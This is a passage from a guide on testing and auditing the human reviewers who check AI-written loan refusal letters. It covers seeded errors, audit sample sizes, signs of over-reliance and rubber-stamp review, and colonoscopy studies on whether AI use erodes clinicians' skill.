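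All these measures treat a piece of advice as either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may accept one part of an AI-written text and doubt another. A reviewer might reject a letter because it gives nine months instead of eight and never notice the missing postcode. The lender should count a hit only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault.

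### Planting errors

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend studies that plant errors in fluent AI text. The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. If the letters name the wrong applicant, reviewers will catch nearly all of the errors, but that doesn't show whether they would notice an omitted postcode.

Seeded errors are most useful when they are modelled on faults that reached applicants and were later found through audits or appeals. Errors that reviewers caught are easier to collect, but, as with the risk score, they leave out the errors reviewers missed. For the loan letters, a tester could remove a decisive input or add a false claim that longer residence alone would have secured the loan. A language model can then rewrite the letter so that awkward wording doesn't reveal the change.

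Each seeded letter should also go through the lender's machine tests. If the tests catch the error, the tester should discard that letter, because reviewers would never see one like it in normal work.

The tester must also check the letters assumed to be sound. If 2% of letters are still wrong after the machine tests, 180 ordinary letters will contain about three or four real errors. A reviewer who finds one should be credited with a hit, so someone has to examine her 18 apparent false alarms before counting them against her.

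Seeding errors at a high rate probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Someone who finds a fault in every tenth letter has a reason to keep looking, unlike the plant operators Bainbridge described. In the lender's protocol, about 85 of the 920 letters (9%) that reviewers read each month are already wrong. If a tester replaced one letter in ten with a seeded one, the share would rise to about 18%. Adding only 20 seeded letters a month would raise it to about 11%, which is much closer to the usual rate.

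Those 20 letters would take 2.5 hours a month at 7.5 minutes each. The team would reach 100 seeded errors in five months, and each reviewer would read 20 in four months. Reviewers should know that the lender plants errors, but not when or in which letters. If test letters have odd reference numbers or always arrive on a Monday, reviewers will soon learn to recognise them.

No seeded letter may reach an applicant, even when a reviewer approves it. It is safest to use a copy of a closed case with the name and address replaced, while the real applicant's letter goes through the usual process without delay. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the seeded letters and account for every one at the end of each day. The mailing system should block any letter on that list. The lender must also keep seeded letters out of customers' files and the data it uses to build its risk score.

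### Auditing the explanations that went out

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch known kinds of fault. To find other kinds, and to estimate how many wrong letters applicants receive, the lender has to audit a random sample of released letters. The sample should include both letters that reviewers approved and letters that nobody read.

An audit that finds no faults gives only an upper limit on the likely fault rate. If a share p of all released letters is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 3%, an auditor would find no faults in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in 100 letters can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. For a clean sample of another size, dividing 3 by the number of letters gives the approximate limit.

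| Letters audited, none faulty | Fault rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a fault rate below 1%, the lender needs about 300 audited letters with no faults. If the auditor finds one fault, the lender needs about 475 letters in total.

These figures assume that the auditor notices every fault. An auditor who catches 70% of them would need about 430 apparently clean letters to support a claim that the fault rate is below 1%. Audits should therefore be slower than ordinary reviews and include fresh reruns of the model. At an assumed 15 minutes each, 300 audits would take 75 hours, half the lender's monthly review budget. The lender could spread them over a year at 25 a month, but the combined result would mean little if the model or the way letters are written changed during that time.

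In the worked protocol, 200 of the lender's wrong letters pass the machine tests. The team stops about 61 of them, which leaves about 139 among roughly 10,000 released, so the lender could not truthfully claim an error rate below 1%. An audit of 300 released letters would find about four wrong ones on average.

### How reviewers change over time

A reviewer who passes a test in January may be working differently by June. Suppose her typical time per letter falls from 7.5 minutes to 4. She may have learned where faults tend to occur, or she may have stopped opening the payslips. If she still catches about the same share of seeded errors, practice is the more likely explanation.

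The lender should therefore record which documents reviewers open as well as how long they take. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on AI but do little checking may be over-relying on it, even when the usual measures show no problem.

Reviewers may also start to write like the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model's help converged on similar phrasing, even after they stopped using the model. A review team could do the same, with every note on a refusal mentioning debt and length of residence because the letters usually do. Reviewers would then agree more often without making better judgements.

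To check for this, the lender can compare each reviewer's notes with the letters, for instance by counting how many words would have to change to turn one into the other. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, because there are few ways to say that a debt ratio was too high. Notes made before the reviewer opens the letter are more informative. If these notes increasingly list the inputs that letters usually name and leave out those with the largest effect in the reruns, the reviewer is probably predicting the letter instead of examining the case.

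### Whether people lose the skill

The most direct recent evidence on whether AI causes the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not others.

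In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. The patients were also slightly younger, although the fall persisted after adjusting for age and sex. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

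In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without it in the first. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but a change in the patients or the workload would also explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues add that the larger falls at the centres with the highest initial rates could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

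In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

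Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

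The two results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after removing the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and their skills may have improved with practice anyway.

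The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study in which Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at it. However, the study covered a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal from one study that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. This caution seems right. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to loan reviewers, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from checking a written reason.

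The lender can directly measure the skill it needs by having reviewers check some seeded letters a few times a year without the AI critic or the prepared reruns. Reviewers would choose the replacement values and run the model themselves. The lender should do this once before it introduces the critic, so that it has a baseline for later results.

### When review has become a formality

A 99% approval rate may mean that nobody is checking, or that nearly all the letters are sound. The lender needs the seeded errors and audits to tell which. The table gives some warning signs and a response to each.

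| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything, including seeded errors | Stop counting their approval as a safeguard, hold back high-harm letters and find out whether they lack time, evidence or training |
| Review times and hit rates fall together | Lower the quota and check whether the riskiest letters get enough time |
| Reviewers approve letters without opening the evidence | Show the contributions and reruns before the letter, and require a note on them |
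| Notes repeat the letter's wording | Collect the notes before the letter appears, and discuss cases where they miss a decisive input |
| Reviewers almost always adopt the critic's view | Include cases where the critic is known to be wrong, and measure RAIR and RSR separately |
| Rejected letters go out unchanged | Give reviewers the power to block release, and have someone outside the team examine each case |
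| Audits keep finding a fault that reviewers never report | Train reviewers on that fault, add it to the seeded errors and look for a machine test |
| Results without AI help get worse | Schedule regular work without the critic and test again |

If reviewers start missing seeded errors, the lender should also recheck a sample of the letters they approved since their last good result. Some applicants may already have acted on a wrong explanation, and the lender can still send them a corrected one.
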